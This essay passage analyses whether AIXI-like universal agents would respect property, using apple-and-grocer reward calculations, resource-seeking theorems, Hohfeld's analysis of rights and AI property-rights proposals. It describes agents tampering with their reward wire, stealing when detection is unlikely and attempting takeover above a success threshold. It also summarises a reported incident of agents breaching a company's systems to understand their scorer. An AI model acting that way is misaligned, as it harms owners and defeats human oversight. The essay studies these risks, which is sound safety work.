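# Respect for private property in AIXI and similar universal agents

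## AIXI and the question of property

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It can learn any environment that a computer program could reproduce, and it always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter described the model in detail in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). Researchers have since studied many variants. The term "universal agent" covers AIXI and any variant that plans over a very broad class of environments, usually all the computable ones.

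The formula that defines AIXI has terms for actions, observations, rewards and computer programs, but none for people or their property. To determine whether a designer could build a rule against taking or using other people's property into such an agent, one first has to understand what the formula does.

### The loop and the formula

AIXI and its environment take turns in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb. The environment responds with a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (a camera image, for instance) and a reward $r_k$, a single number. The cycles continue up to a last cycle $m$, called the horizon. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess environment, for example, might give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

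Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that cannot read each other's working memory. The agent therefore learns about a grocer or a neighbour only through percepts. The model includes a reward because human beings will eventually be the agent's environment, and they want to dictate what counts as good. In plain AIXI, they can do so only through the reward $r_k$.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compressed the whole model into one line:

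$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1\ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, and $q$ is a program for it. Each program is a world-model that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs a sequence of percepts. The condition under the last sum admits only programs whose output matches the percepts in question, including every percept the agent has already received. Each admitted program contributes a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights make up the universal prior, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. They formalise Occam's razor by giving simple world-models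 more weight while still giving complicated ones a little.

The bracket $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is the total reward from the present cycle to the horizon. Hutter uses this total because an agent that maximised only its next reward would play chess very badly, since the reward comes at the end of the game.

Everything to the left of the bracket is planning. Each $\sum$ averages over the possible next percepts, each $\max$ selects the best action, and the two alternate because the agent sees a percept before each new choice. Suppose a coin lies under a red cup or a blue cup with equal probability, lifting the correct cup earns 10, and the agent may peek first. A plan fixed in advance, such as lifting the red cup, earns 5 on average, while a plan that depends on what the agent sees when it peeks earns 10. The formula includes the second plan only because there is a $\max$ to the right of the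 first $\sum$. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the best action rather than its value.

### Learning with two programs

AIXI learns by dropping each program as soon as its output contradicts the history. The condition under the last sum does this, so AIXI has no separate rule for learning.

An agent faces a door with a button and has only two world-models. Program A is 10 bits long and predicts that pressing the button opens the door, which earns a reward of 5. Program B is 12 bits long and predicts that the door stays shut and the reward is 0. Both fit everything the agent has seen so far. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, a ratio of four to one, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a posterior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. (Hutter's formula omits the rescaling, because dividing every option's value by the same number does not change which one is largest.) The expected reward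 for pressing is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4. The agent presses, and the door stays shut. Program A's output no longer matches what the agent has seen, so its weight drops out of the sum. B now has a posterior of 1, and the expected reward for a second press is 0.

The result is less tidy when AIXI considers all programs. Suppose that in one 20-bit program the door opens on every press except the first. After the first press fails, this program is still consistent with the history and has 1/256 of B's weight, so a second press is worth about 0.02. AIXI drops a strange hypothesis only when the history contradicts it. Chance needs no special treatment, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

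If the true environment is computable, AIXI's predictions converge on those of the true environment along the history that the agent experiences. Accurate predictions do not guarantee good results, however. Hutter gives the example of two possible worlds in which the first action determines all later rewards. One choice leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and the other to 0, and the choices are swapped between the worlds. No agent can do well in both. AIXI is therefore optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI does not collect the highest reward in each environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. This matters for property because an agent that could learn a rule only by breaking it would learn too late to prevent a taking that nobody can reverse.

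### Why anyone reasons with an agent that cannot run

Nobody can run AIXI, because its last sum ranges over infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can separate those that run forever without printing their next percept from those that are merely slow. Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable, meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but could never confirm that the guesses had settled. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) caution that AIXI may not be limit-computable unless one accepts an action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

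Hutter's cut-down version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps, and needs computing time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. At 100 bits, $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$. Rougher approximations do run, and one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified poker without anyone giving it the rules. These games are far simpler than an everyday setting involving property, such as a shop with a grocer in it.

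Theorists use AIXI anyway because its definition is complete. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) compare the practice to the study of spaceflight before Sputnik, when people used known physical law to work out what a spacecraft could do before anyone could build one. They grant that the original AIXI does not count as exploratory engineering because it is uncomputable, so they rely on finite variants. The safety problems they discuss do not depend on infinite computation. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI as the gold standard that practical general-purpose programs should aim for. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. They compare it, more modestly, to thermodynamics, a sound theory that does not explain how to build an engine.

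AIXI is a useful idealisation for testing a rule about property because it never fails for lack of planning or computing power. If it takes someone else's apple despite the rule, the fault lies in the rule or in the evidence the agent had to apply it to. If AIXI obeys the rule, that is much weaker evidence about real machines, because the rule could still fail in a machine that cannot tell whose apple it is looking at.

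### The apple and the grocer

In his 2012 overview, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, placed in society. Its reward depends on its own condition (battery level, state of its limbs) and on marks from a teacher. He asks whether pure reward maximisers would be "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers" or friendly. He leaves the question open, suspects that much depends on the robot's upbringing, and calls many of these questions essentially unexplored.

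A definite answer is possible in a much smaller case. An agent in a grocer's shop gets 10 units of reward for holding an apple and loses 1 if it pays the grocer.

| Action | Apple | Payment | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the apple | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| Take the apple | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent makes this choice in the last cycle, $k = m$, so the choice has no later consequences, and suppose it has learned enough that every world-model with any real weight gives these totals. The formula then reduces to a single $\arg\max$ over 9, 10 and 0, which returns "take". The result is the same in an earlier cycle if later rewards don't depend on the current choice. If those rewards add up to $C$, the agent compares $C + 9$, $C + 10$ and $C$.

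The negative reward is harmless. Hutter (2003) assumes that rewards are never negative, but he needs this only for AIXItl, so *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) drops the assumption. Anyone who prefers to keep it can add 1 to every reward, which gives 10, 11 and 1 in the same order.

Taking the apple scores higher than buying it at any price above zero, even a hundredth of a unit. Even if the agent had a perfect model of the grocer, his accounts and the law of theft, the totals would still be 9, 10 and 0, because the grocer's loss affects only his own reward. The result does not imply hostility toward him, since buying and taking would tie if the apple were free.

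### Respect that pays and respect that is built in

Between November 2007 and April 2008, people on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, argued about how an AI would carry out a request for an apple. Tim Freeman had circulated a design for an AIXI-like agent that infers what people want from their behaviour and counts harm to them more heavily than help. Wei Dai asked how the AI would know whether to pick an apple or buy one, and from which store, if someone said "please get an apple for me". Freeman (2007), in *UCaRtMaAI paper*, replied that this would depend on the simplest explanations of the speaker's goals, given how that person and everyone else had behaved before. He added that he lacked the brainpower to run the algorithm and work out the answer himself.

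By the following April, the discussion had turned to property itself. Byrne Hobart thought that property rights rest on agreements, and that an agent incapable of making commitments about the future could hardly have them. In *Agreements*, Freeman (2008) conceded that his scheme could not specify anything about commitments, because it contains no statements. His agent might learn to talk and make promises, but when the time came to keep a promise, the promise would be in the past, and the agent's only incentive to keep it would be the consequences of doing so.

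Freeman's remark about his own design also fits AIXI exactly. The rewards in the bracket start at $r_k$, the present cycle. The past enters the formula only through the condition on programs, where it serves as evidence about what will happen next. But ownership depends largely on the past. The apples belong to the grocer because he paid a farmer for them last week. AIXI can know about that sale and use it to predict that the grocer will object, but the sale does not by itself count against taking the apple.

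Freeman then asked the list whether anyone knew of a proposal that would get an AI to keep its agreements "for some reason beyond expedience". He doubted that expedience would be enough, since an AI that had taken over would no longer have an expedient reason to keep them. An agent has expedient respect for property if it leaves the apple alone because it would lose more reward later than it would gain by taking it. It has built-in respect if it would pay the grocer even when taking the apple is safe, and so accepts a reward of 9 when it could have had 10. Both kinds of respect would produce the same behavior in a well-guarded shop, so to tell them apart one would have to remove the guards and make sure the agent knew they were gone.

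In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that letting AI systems own property would give them a self-interested reason to respect it. They would have something to lose if the legal system broke down, and each would fear being the next victim if expropriation became normal. He makes the same case in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, where he argues that AIs that had come to rely on the property system would not steal from humans, because theft would undermine it. This may well be a good reason not to expropriate a whole population, but it is a much weaker reason not to take one apple that nobody misses, because that theft would not undermine the system. The argument also depends on there being other parties strong enough to expropriate the agent.

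Peter (2007), a blogger who had followed the SL4 discussion, objected in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect* that a built-in rule to respect property would be either redundant or harmful, and thought that worrying about whether the AI pays the grocer was misplaced. If property rights are good for people, Peter argued, an AI that maximises human utility will work that out. If it concludes otherwise, and our other checks on it find no flaw, Peter saw no reason not to accept that it has found something better.

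This argument is strong if the agent already has the right goal. But it depends heavily on the checks, as Peter partly concedes when he writes that if we cannot verify what the AI does to human happiness, we probably do not understand what we mean by maximising utility. That was the situation in 2007, and it gives a designer some reason to want the grocer paid in the meantime. The argument does not apply to AIXI, which maximises the number in its reward channel. Human utility affects its choice in the shop only to the extent that somebody has arranged for that number to track it.

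## When reward alone leads the agent to steal, and when to pay

The easiest way to make the grocer's loss matter to AIXI is to punish theft. Suppose the agent believes that someone will catch it with probability $p$ if it takes the apple, and that capture costs it $L$ units of reward. Taking the apple is then worth $10 - pL$ on average. Buying it is still worth 9, so the agent pays when

$$9 > 10 - pL, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad pL > 1.$$

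In the condition $pL > 1$, the 1 is the price of the apple, so for an item that costs 50 the condition becomes $pL > 50$. With $L = 20$ and a one-in-ten chance of capture, $pL$ is 2 and the agent buys the apple, because its expected reward is 9 from buying and 8 from stealing. If the chance of capture falls to 4 per cent, $pL$ is 0.8 and the agent steals, because the expected reward from stealing rises to 9.2. $L$ covers everything the agent loses if caught, including the apple itself if the grocer takes it back.

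Both numbers are the agent's own estimates, averaged over its world-models by their posterior weights. A dummy camera therefore deters the agent as well as a real one until the agent learns that it is fake, and a real camera has no deterrent effect if the agent has no reason to suspect it is there. AIXI counts rewards only up to its horizon, so a court that takes longer than that to reach a verdict doesn't deter it from stealing.

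An agent with many visits ahead may steal even when $pL$ is far above 1. Suppose it gives equal probability to a world-model in which a guard catches every theft and the fine is 20, and to one with no guard. Then $pL$ is 10, so the agent would pay if it had only one visit. But stealing also reveals which model is right, which helps the agent choose on later visits. With $N$ visits left, paying every time earns $9N$. Stealing once and then acting on the result earns $9N - 19$ if there is a guard and $10N$ if there isn't, an average of $9.5N - 9.5$. This is more than $9N$ when $N$ exceeds 19, so an agent with 20 visits left steals the first apple to find out whether there is a guard.

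A lifelong ban from the shop deters theft better than a fine. At the same even odds of being caught, the agent pays on every visit except the last, when it has no future trade to lose.

AIXI already plans perfectly, so only its knowledge and the range of actions open to it can vary. More knowledge or more available actions tend to lower $p$, $L$ or both. The invented figures below illustrate two ways the agent can come to commit the same theft.

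| Agent | $p$ | $L$ | $pL$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy thief | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | pays |
| Thief who knows when the grocer looks away | 0.04 | 20 | 0.8 | takes |
| Thief whom nobody can hold | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | takes |

The last agent steals openly. Power can also raise $L$, since a rich agent has more to lose than a poor one, but only if somebody is still strong enough to take its wealth away.

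### Regions, resources and a shop the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, asked when an agent would leave an entire part of the world alone. They wanted to formalize Steve Omohundro's argument that highly capable AI systems would tend to gather resources whatever their goals were, because resources help with almost any goal.

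Their universe consists of regions numbered 1 to $n$, and region $i$ has a state $s_i$. At each time step the agent chooses an action for every region, and each region's action and current state determine its next state. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it has sent there. Each action may return more or fewer resources to the pool than it used. Resources can include energy, matter, technology, and whatever else the agent needs to reach a distant region.

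The agent stops after some number of steps, and only the final state counts:

$$U(s_1,\ldots,s_n) = U_1(s_1) + \cdots + U_n(s_n).$$

The agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest $U$. The model has no uncertainty, so the agent knows the outcome of every strategy.

Let region $h$ be the grocer's shop. The agent is indifferent to the shop if $U_h$ has the same value in every state, whether the shelves are full or bare. It then has no reason to act there except to get resources it can use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that never leaves the agent with fewer resources than it put in and at some point brings in new ones. Their example is building a solar panel, which uses energy that the panel later returns. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with.

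They prove three theorems about such an agent:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region, and some optimal strategy leaves enough resources idle to fund a cheap lunch there, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The agent gains nothing by abstaining, though it may gain nothing by taking either.
- Let $u$ be the best result the agent can get outside the region without using anything from it. If a cheap lunch in the region would pay for a plan elsewhere worth more than $u$, then every optimal strategy takes from the region.
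- Suppose the agent does care about the region, but its state can change the agent's utility by at most $\Delta$. Every optimal strategy still takes from it if the plan elsewhere is worth more than $u + \Delta$.

A numerical example illustrates the last of these. The agent can reach 100 without the grocer's stock and 105 with it. If the state of the shop matters to it by at most 3, it takes the stock, because 105 exceeds 100 plus 3. If the shop matters by as much as 8, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent takes the stock. An agent indifferent to the state of the shop is certain to leave it alone only if taking anything there would lose the agent more, there or elsewhere, than it would gain. If the stock is merely useless to the agent, it does equally well whether it takes the stock or leaves it.

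Their toy example, the Bit Universe, shows that an agent can care about the shop without respecting it. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

Suppose the grocer keeps his shop at 1010, which he likes, and the field next door is at 0000. The agent gives each 1 in the field a weight of 1. The best strategies for three different weights on the shop are as follows.

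| Weight on the shop | Shop at the end | Field at the end | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 0.25 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 2 | 1111 | one 1, three X | 9 |

An agent that is indifferent to the shop, or cares about it only a little, burns all of it to fill the field with 1s. An agent that cares about the shop a lot burns most of the field to fill the shop with 1s. The grocer never gets his 1010 back, because none of these utility functions includes what he wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that in this universe, whatever the weights, the agent leaves at most one 0 in a region it cares about and sets the rest to 1 or burns them.

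They use the model against several optimistic arguments. Frank Tipler had claimed that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. But the shop is still worth something to the agent when there is plenty elsewhere. Showing that the agent would leave it alone requires showing that stripping it uses more resources than it yields, and the Earth has a lot to take. A square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and carries on average about another $10^8$ joules in living matter. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall had argued that intelligent systems would find it in their interest to cooperate and trade. In the model, that is true as long as trade brings in more than force, which is the condition $pL > 1$ on a larger scale. If seizing the stock provokes retaliation that uses up the proceeds, the theft no longer counts as a "cheap lunch".

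The model makes taking easier than it would be for AIXI. Its agent acts in every region at every step, and delay does it no harm because only the final state matters. AIXI takes one action per cycle and has a finite number of cycles, so it may never act in a poor region if other actions earn more reward. AIXI also has to learn what its actions lead to. In the model, regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, whereas a real shop shares a street and a police force with its neighbours.

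Other writers doubt that such results reveal much about actual AI systems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds a more abstract framework and concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals has at least some truth but may have limited predictive use. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, includes the model in a series of theorems whose reach he questions. The theorems still hold, within their assumptions, for an agent that really does maximise. A designer who wants such an agent to leave the shop as it is must either give it some reason to want that or limit how it maximises.

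### Taking the device that issues the reward

So far the reward has come directly from the apple. In practice, somebody has to send the agent its 10 units. Suppose an operator owns a device with a sensor that detects apples and a wire that carries the reward to the agent. Punishment presumably travels along the same wire. The agent might then do better by taking the device instead of the apples.

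Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with how its reward is provided. Suppose a device sends the agent its reward as a signal through a wire, and the operator intends the reward to depend on apples. Two world-models fit everything the agent has seen. In the far model, reward depends on apples, and in the near model, it depends on the signal in the wire, whatever causes that signal. The two make the same predictions while the device works as intended, so the agent can find out which is right only by interfering with the device. If it concludes that reward depended on the signal all along, no observation can prove it wrong.

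The experiment is worth trying even for an agent that doubts the near model. Suppose the agent has 100 cycles left, earns a reward of 9 per cycle by buying apples, and could send itself up to 100 per cycle if it controlled the wire. It gives the near model a probability of 1 per cent. Without the experiment, the agent earns 900. If it spends one cycle on the experiment and the far model is right, it loses that cycle's 9 and ends with 891. If the near model is right, the agent gets 10,000. Its expected reward from experimenting is about 982, so it experiments. It would do so at any probability above roughly one in a thousand.

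The argument rests on six assumptions. The agent must generate hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human being, or it would never consider the near model. It must rationally weigh what it would gain and lose by learning. Its starting weights must not strongly favour the far model, and the experiment must sacrifice little reward under both models. The argument also assumes that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably perform any feat that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out. Finally, it assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win. In this example, the opponents are the people who want to keep their device.

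AIXI meets the assumptions about hypotheses and learning by construction. Its starting weights come from the universal prior, which halves a model's weight for each extra bit of length. With 100 cycles left, a threshold of one in a thousand therefore allows the near model to be about nine bits longer than the far one. With 1,000 cycles left, the allowance grows to about 13 bits. There is no obvious reason for the near model to be longer at all, since AIXI's reward is by definition a number that arrives in its percept.

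An agent that has seized the device still has to keep it. If a million cycles remain at 100 units each, cutting the chance of losing control by one in a million is worth 100 units, as much as ten free apples. More walls, spare parts and energy can nearly always cut that chance further. The agent therefore has a use for almost everything in every region, including the grocer's, which is the condition under which every optimal strategy in the resource model takes from a region. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion goes well beyond interference with a wire and depends on assumptions about what the agent can do and whom it can beat. A reader may accept the near and far models without accepting those assumptions.

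One could accept the argument for AIXI but reject it for trained systems, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward and need not leave the system wanting reward. Someone who plays a video game for a high score may understand exactly how the game keeps score and still have no interest in a score obtained by cheating. The interviewer raised this question with Cohen in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Defenders of the argument can answer that the agent's deeper reasons don't matter, because an agent that reliably does what earns the most reward will tamper when tampering earns the most. But that answer depends on whether training produces agents that are so reliable in those situations, and we can't settle that with the abstract argument. This question doesn't arise for AIXI, because its formula maximises only the sum of rewards.

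Another reply is that the agent could lose a lot of reward by experimenting with the device. If clumsy meddling usually brings a very bad reward, a system that learns by trial and error may settle into its task and never discover that skilful meddling brings more reward. This seems right for many simple learners. The risk of a bad reward is much less of a safeguard against an agent that can work out from its world-models how to meddle skilfully the first time.

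Cohen and colleagues also discuss several ways to avoid the problem, along with their main worries about each: myopia, imitation of human behaviour, quantilization (picking at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions, instead of the best one), risk aversion, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a goal from what people do. Myopia is the easiest to test on the example. If the agent looks only one cycle ahead, the experiment is worth 1 per cent of 100, which is 1, and buying an apple is worth 9, so the agent leaves the wire alone. (The boxed agent BoMAI relies on a limit of this sort.) But the agent also ignores a fine that arrives next week, so it steals the apple. A designer who shortens the horizon therefore has to make punishments faster to deter theft.

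In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked, and that they joined in despite recognising that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks. Unlike AIXI, these agents are trained language models that plan imperfectly, and the report does not establish that they wanted reward for its own sake. It does support the narrower claim, which also fits the apple example, that an agent can intrude on an owner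 without any ill will toward him, simply because he has something that bears on its score.

### What universal agents can learn about each other

If the agent is too strong for the grocer to deter, other agents of similar strength might deter it, and then $p$ and $L$ depend on how well these agents predict one another. This is a problem for plain AIXI because its world-models are computable programs and AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of the worlds it considers contains a second AIXI.

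Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain of truth problem. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive probability to the way the other agents actually behave. In infinitely repeated games, agents whose beliefs all contain a grain of truth and who all plan optimally end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could do noticeably better by changing its behaviour alone. The problem is to find a large set of policies that also contains each agent's best responses to its beliefs about which of those policies the others follow.

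*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The example starts with a set of policies that cooperate until some fixed time, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any belief about such an opponent is also in the set, so two such players can predict each other. If the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set. Adding that response would change the beliefs, which would change the best response again, and so on.

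Leike and colleagues get around this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than $p$?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. A program could create a paradox by querying the oracle for its own more likely output and then giving the other one. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. For this program it answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the program is equally likely to output either, which is consistent with the oracle's answer. With access to such an oracle, an AIXI-like agent can consider a set of environments that includes ones with other agents as powerful as itself. Leike and colleagues also prove that one such oracle is limit-computable, so a computer could approximate it.

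Optimal policies exist for all the agents and form an equilibrium if the agents know the rules of the game, but ordinary Bayesian agents can fail if they have to learn the rules. For example, an agent may start out nearly certain that any departure from its habits will bring a reward of 0 forever. It then never departs from them, so it never learns that it was mistaken. Leike and colleagues show two such agents playing matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. One agent repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads, although the second could win every round by reacting to the pattern.

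Agents that use Thompson sampling do better. Such an agent draws one world-model at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that model were true, and draws again. The randomness makes it explore enough, and a group of such agents converges to an approximate equilibrium in any computable environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work, covering both known and unknown games, and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy.

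These results are encouraging for property in one respect, because they mean that universal agents could in principle learn that other agents punish theft. But the repeated dilemma above has both good and bad equilibria. The players may cooperate forever, or they may both defect forever after some point, which is permanent mutual theft if defecting means stealing. A Thompson sampler that draws a world-model without guards will steal for as long as it acts on that model, so it will have committed real thefts before it comes to respect property. The rigid Bayesian agent can instead explore too little. If it is nearly certain that theft leads to ruin, it leaves the apple alone without ever testing that belief, until honest work yields so little reward that near-certain ruin looks no worse.

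*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) builds on AIXI and adds a different reason to cooperate. AIXI treats its own actions as free choices that stand outside the world it predicts. The agents in this paper predict their own actions along with their percepts, and they model themselves as part of a universe that may contain similar agents. An agent's own choice is then evidence about what a similar agent will do. In the extreme case, two identical copies play a prisoner's dilemma. Under standard game theory, each should defect. But each of these agents expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates.

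An example with property shows how similar two agents must be for reward alone to keep them from stealing. Two AIs each own an orchard. If both leave the other's trees alone, each earns 9. If both raid, each earns 4. If only one raids, the raider earns 12 and the victim 2. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always raids, since raiding earns it 12 instead of 9 if the other doesn't raid, and 4 instead of 2 if the other does. Suppose instead that each expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability $c$. Leaving the trees alone is then worth $9c + 2(1-c)$, and raiding is worth $4c + 12(1-c)$, so leaving them alone is better when $c$ exceeds two thirds.

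Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universal prior always makes such an agent expect some connection between its own behaviour and its environment, because a universe full of similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one full of different agents. If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their behaviour also converges to being approximately optimal by those beliefs, including the ones about similarity. To meet this condition, Meulemans and colleagues introduce a new predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

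Some connection may still fall short of two thirds, however, and the grocer's behaviour is unlikely to be closely connected to the agent's. He runs on different machinery, came about in a different way and faces different choices. An agent that considers him very different from itself learns little about his behaviour from its own, and at $c = 0.5$ it raids. Similar agents may find it easier to respect one another's orchards, but they may also find it easier to combine against someone unlike them. The agents in the METR report cooperated on a large scale against a third party.

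### Letting AIs own property

If reward is the only thing that moves the agent, one can try to make honest dealing pay more. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make this case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They think that humans and capable AIs with different goals would by default find themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where each has reason to strike before the other does. The humans can switch the AI off or change its goals, and the AI knows it. Salib and Goldstein propose to give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Trade would then bring both sides a stream of gains that a fight would cut off. (Whether an agent that looks only forward can keep a contract is a separate difficulty.)

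Assadi's argument, by contrast, rests on what AIs would lose if the property system broke down. The two arguments complement each other, because an AI that trades successfully comes to own things and then has a stake in the rules that protect them. Their main attraction is that neither requires anyone to have got the AI's values right. In the apple example, both proposals work by raising $L$.

Whether property rights deter an AI from a takeover depends on how its reward with those rights compares with its expected reward from attacking. Suppose an AI earns 1 unit of reward per cycle if it has no rights, because its owner keeps the rest, and 9 if it can own and trade. A successful takeover brings it 10 per cycle and a failed one 0. If the takeover succeeds with probability $s$, the expected reward from attempting it is $10s$ per cycle, so the AI attacks once $s$ exceeds 0.1 if it has no rights,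 but only once $s$ exceeds 0.9 if it has them. Rights would therefore make a large difference with agents that might win but probably wouldn't.

It is still a threshold, and an agent that grows more capable can cross it, which was Freeman's worry about expedience. The threshold would disappear only if trade always earned the AI more than takeover. In the resource model, the agent trades only until force brings in more. Hall appeals to comparative advantage, which lets two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but those gains may be smaller than what the AI could get from using the grocer's land and energy if he were gone.

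A defender can answer that $s$ will stay low because other AIs with property would have a reason to help stop a thief, for fear of being next. Assadi relies on this fear, and it is the strongest part of his case, but it works only if the AIs expect an attack on human owners to endanger their own holdings. They need not expect that. Legal systems have often protected the property of some groups while taking that of others, and AIs that recognise one another as similar could protect only each other's property.

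An AI that is allowed to own property can save and spend its savings on computers, energy and protection. The rights that raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore also help to raise $s$, and the incentive itself does not ensure that the threshold rises faster than $s$.

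## What a rule of property has to say

Paying the grocer is not always in the agent's interest, so a designer who wants him paid every time has to build in a rule. "Do not take other people's things" is too vague to put into a formula. The designer needs a violation function V, which takes a complete course of events, written $\omega$, and returns 1 if the agent violates someone's property rights at any point in it and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only percepts, so it would also have to infer which course of events it is in. That is a separate problem, because even someone who saw everything that happened in the shop would need a definition of a violation to identify one.

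### What the grocer has when he owns an apple

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things. His article, which *An Introduction to the Modern Philosophy of Property* reprints in part, pairs each of the four with the other person's corresponding legal position. The four pairs for the grocer and his apple are as follows.

| The grocer has | In the case of the apple | Other people have |
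|---|---|---|
| a claim | that the agent not take it | a duty not to take it |
| a liberty, or privilege | to eat it himself | no claim that he refrain |
| a power | to sell, lend or abandon it | a liability: he can change their legal position |
| an immunity | against anyone else selling it | a disability: they cannot change his |

On this analysis, the grocer's ownership of an apple consists of relations between the grocer and other people, not a link to the apple itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* describes ownership as a great many such relations with respect to a thing.

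Two of Hohfeld's distinctions affect what V should return. First, a liberty does not imply a claim. If an apple tree grows on common land, everyone is at liberty to pick the fruit, but nobody has a claim that the others leave it alone. An agent that takes the last apple therefore violates nobody's property rights, even if someone else wanted it. Second, someone can have a power without being at liberty to use it. Hohfeld's example is a landowner who has contracted not to sell to a particular buyer. Similarly, suppose the grocer has promised his last apple to a neighbour but sells it to the agent. He had the power to sell it, so the sale is valid and the agent owns the apple, but he was not at liberty to do so and has broken his duty to the neighbour.

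In 1961 the legal scholar A. M. Honoré split ordinary ownership into eleven "incidents". An owner may possess the thing, use it, manage it (decide who may use it and how), keep the income from it, and consume or destroy it. Nobody may expropriate it. He can pass his ownership on, and it does not expire. He must not use the thing harmfully, creditors can take it to pay his debts, and when a lease or similar interest ends, the tenant's rights return to the owner.

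Different people can hold these incidents in the same thing. If the grocer rents his shop, an agent that enters at night breaches the grocer's right to possess it, and an agent that knocks down a wall wrongs the landlord as well. Some theorists conclude that "property" is only a name for whatever bundle of entitlements the law grants, and that it is pointless to ask who the real owner is. Others reply that in many countries one person very often holds all the incidents in a movable good such as an umbrella.

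V usually needs only a single owner's name for an apple, but for a shop, a river or a fishing ground it must specify who has a claim against each kind of act. Even a sole owner doesn't have a claim against every act. Schmidtz points out in *Property* that easements, zoning laws and other restrictions have always limited ownership in the Anglo-American tradition. If a public path crosses the grocer's orchard, an agent can walk along it without asking him and breach none of his claims.

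### Four parts and five apples

A designer can now build V from four parts. Let $u$ be an event that involves a thing $x$ at time $t$, and let $i$ be a person.

- Ownership, $O$: at time $t$, person $i$ has a claim against others doing things like $u$ to $x$ without permission.
- Use, $T$: the event $u$ is a taking or a use of $x$.
- Consent, $C$: person $i$ has agreed to $u$.
- Causation, $B$: the agent brought $u$ about.

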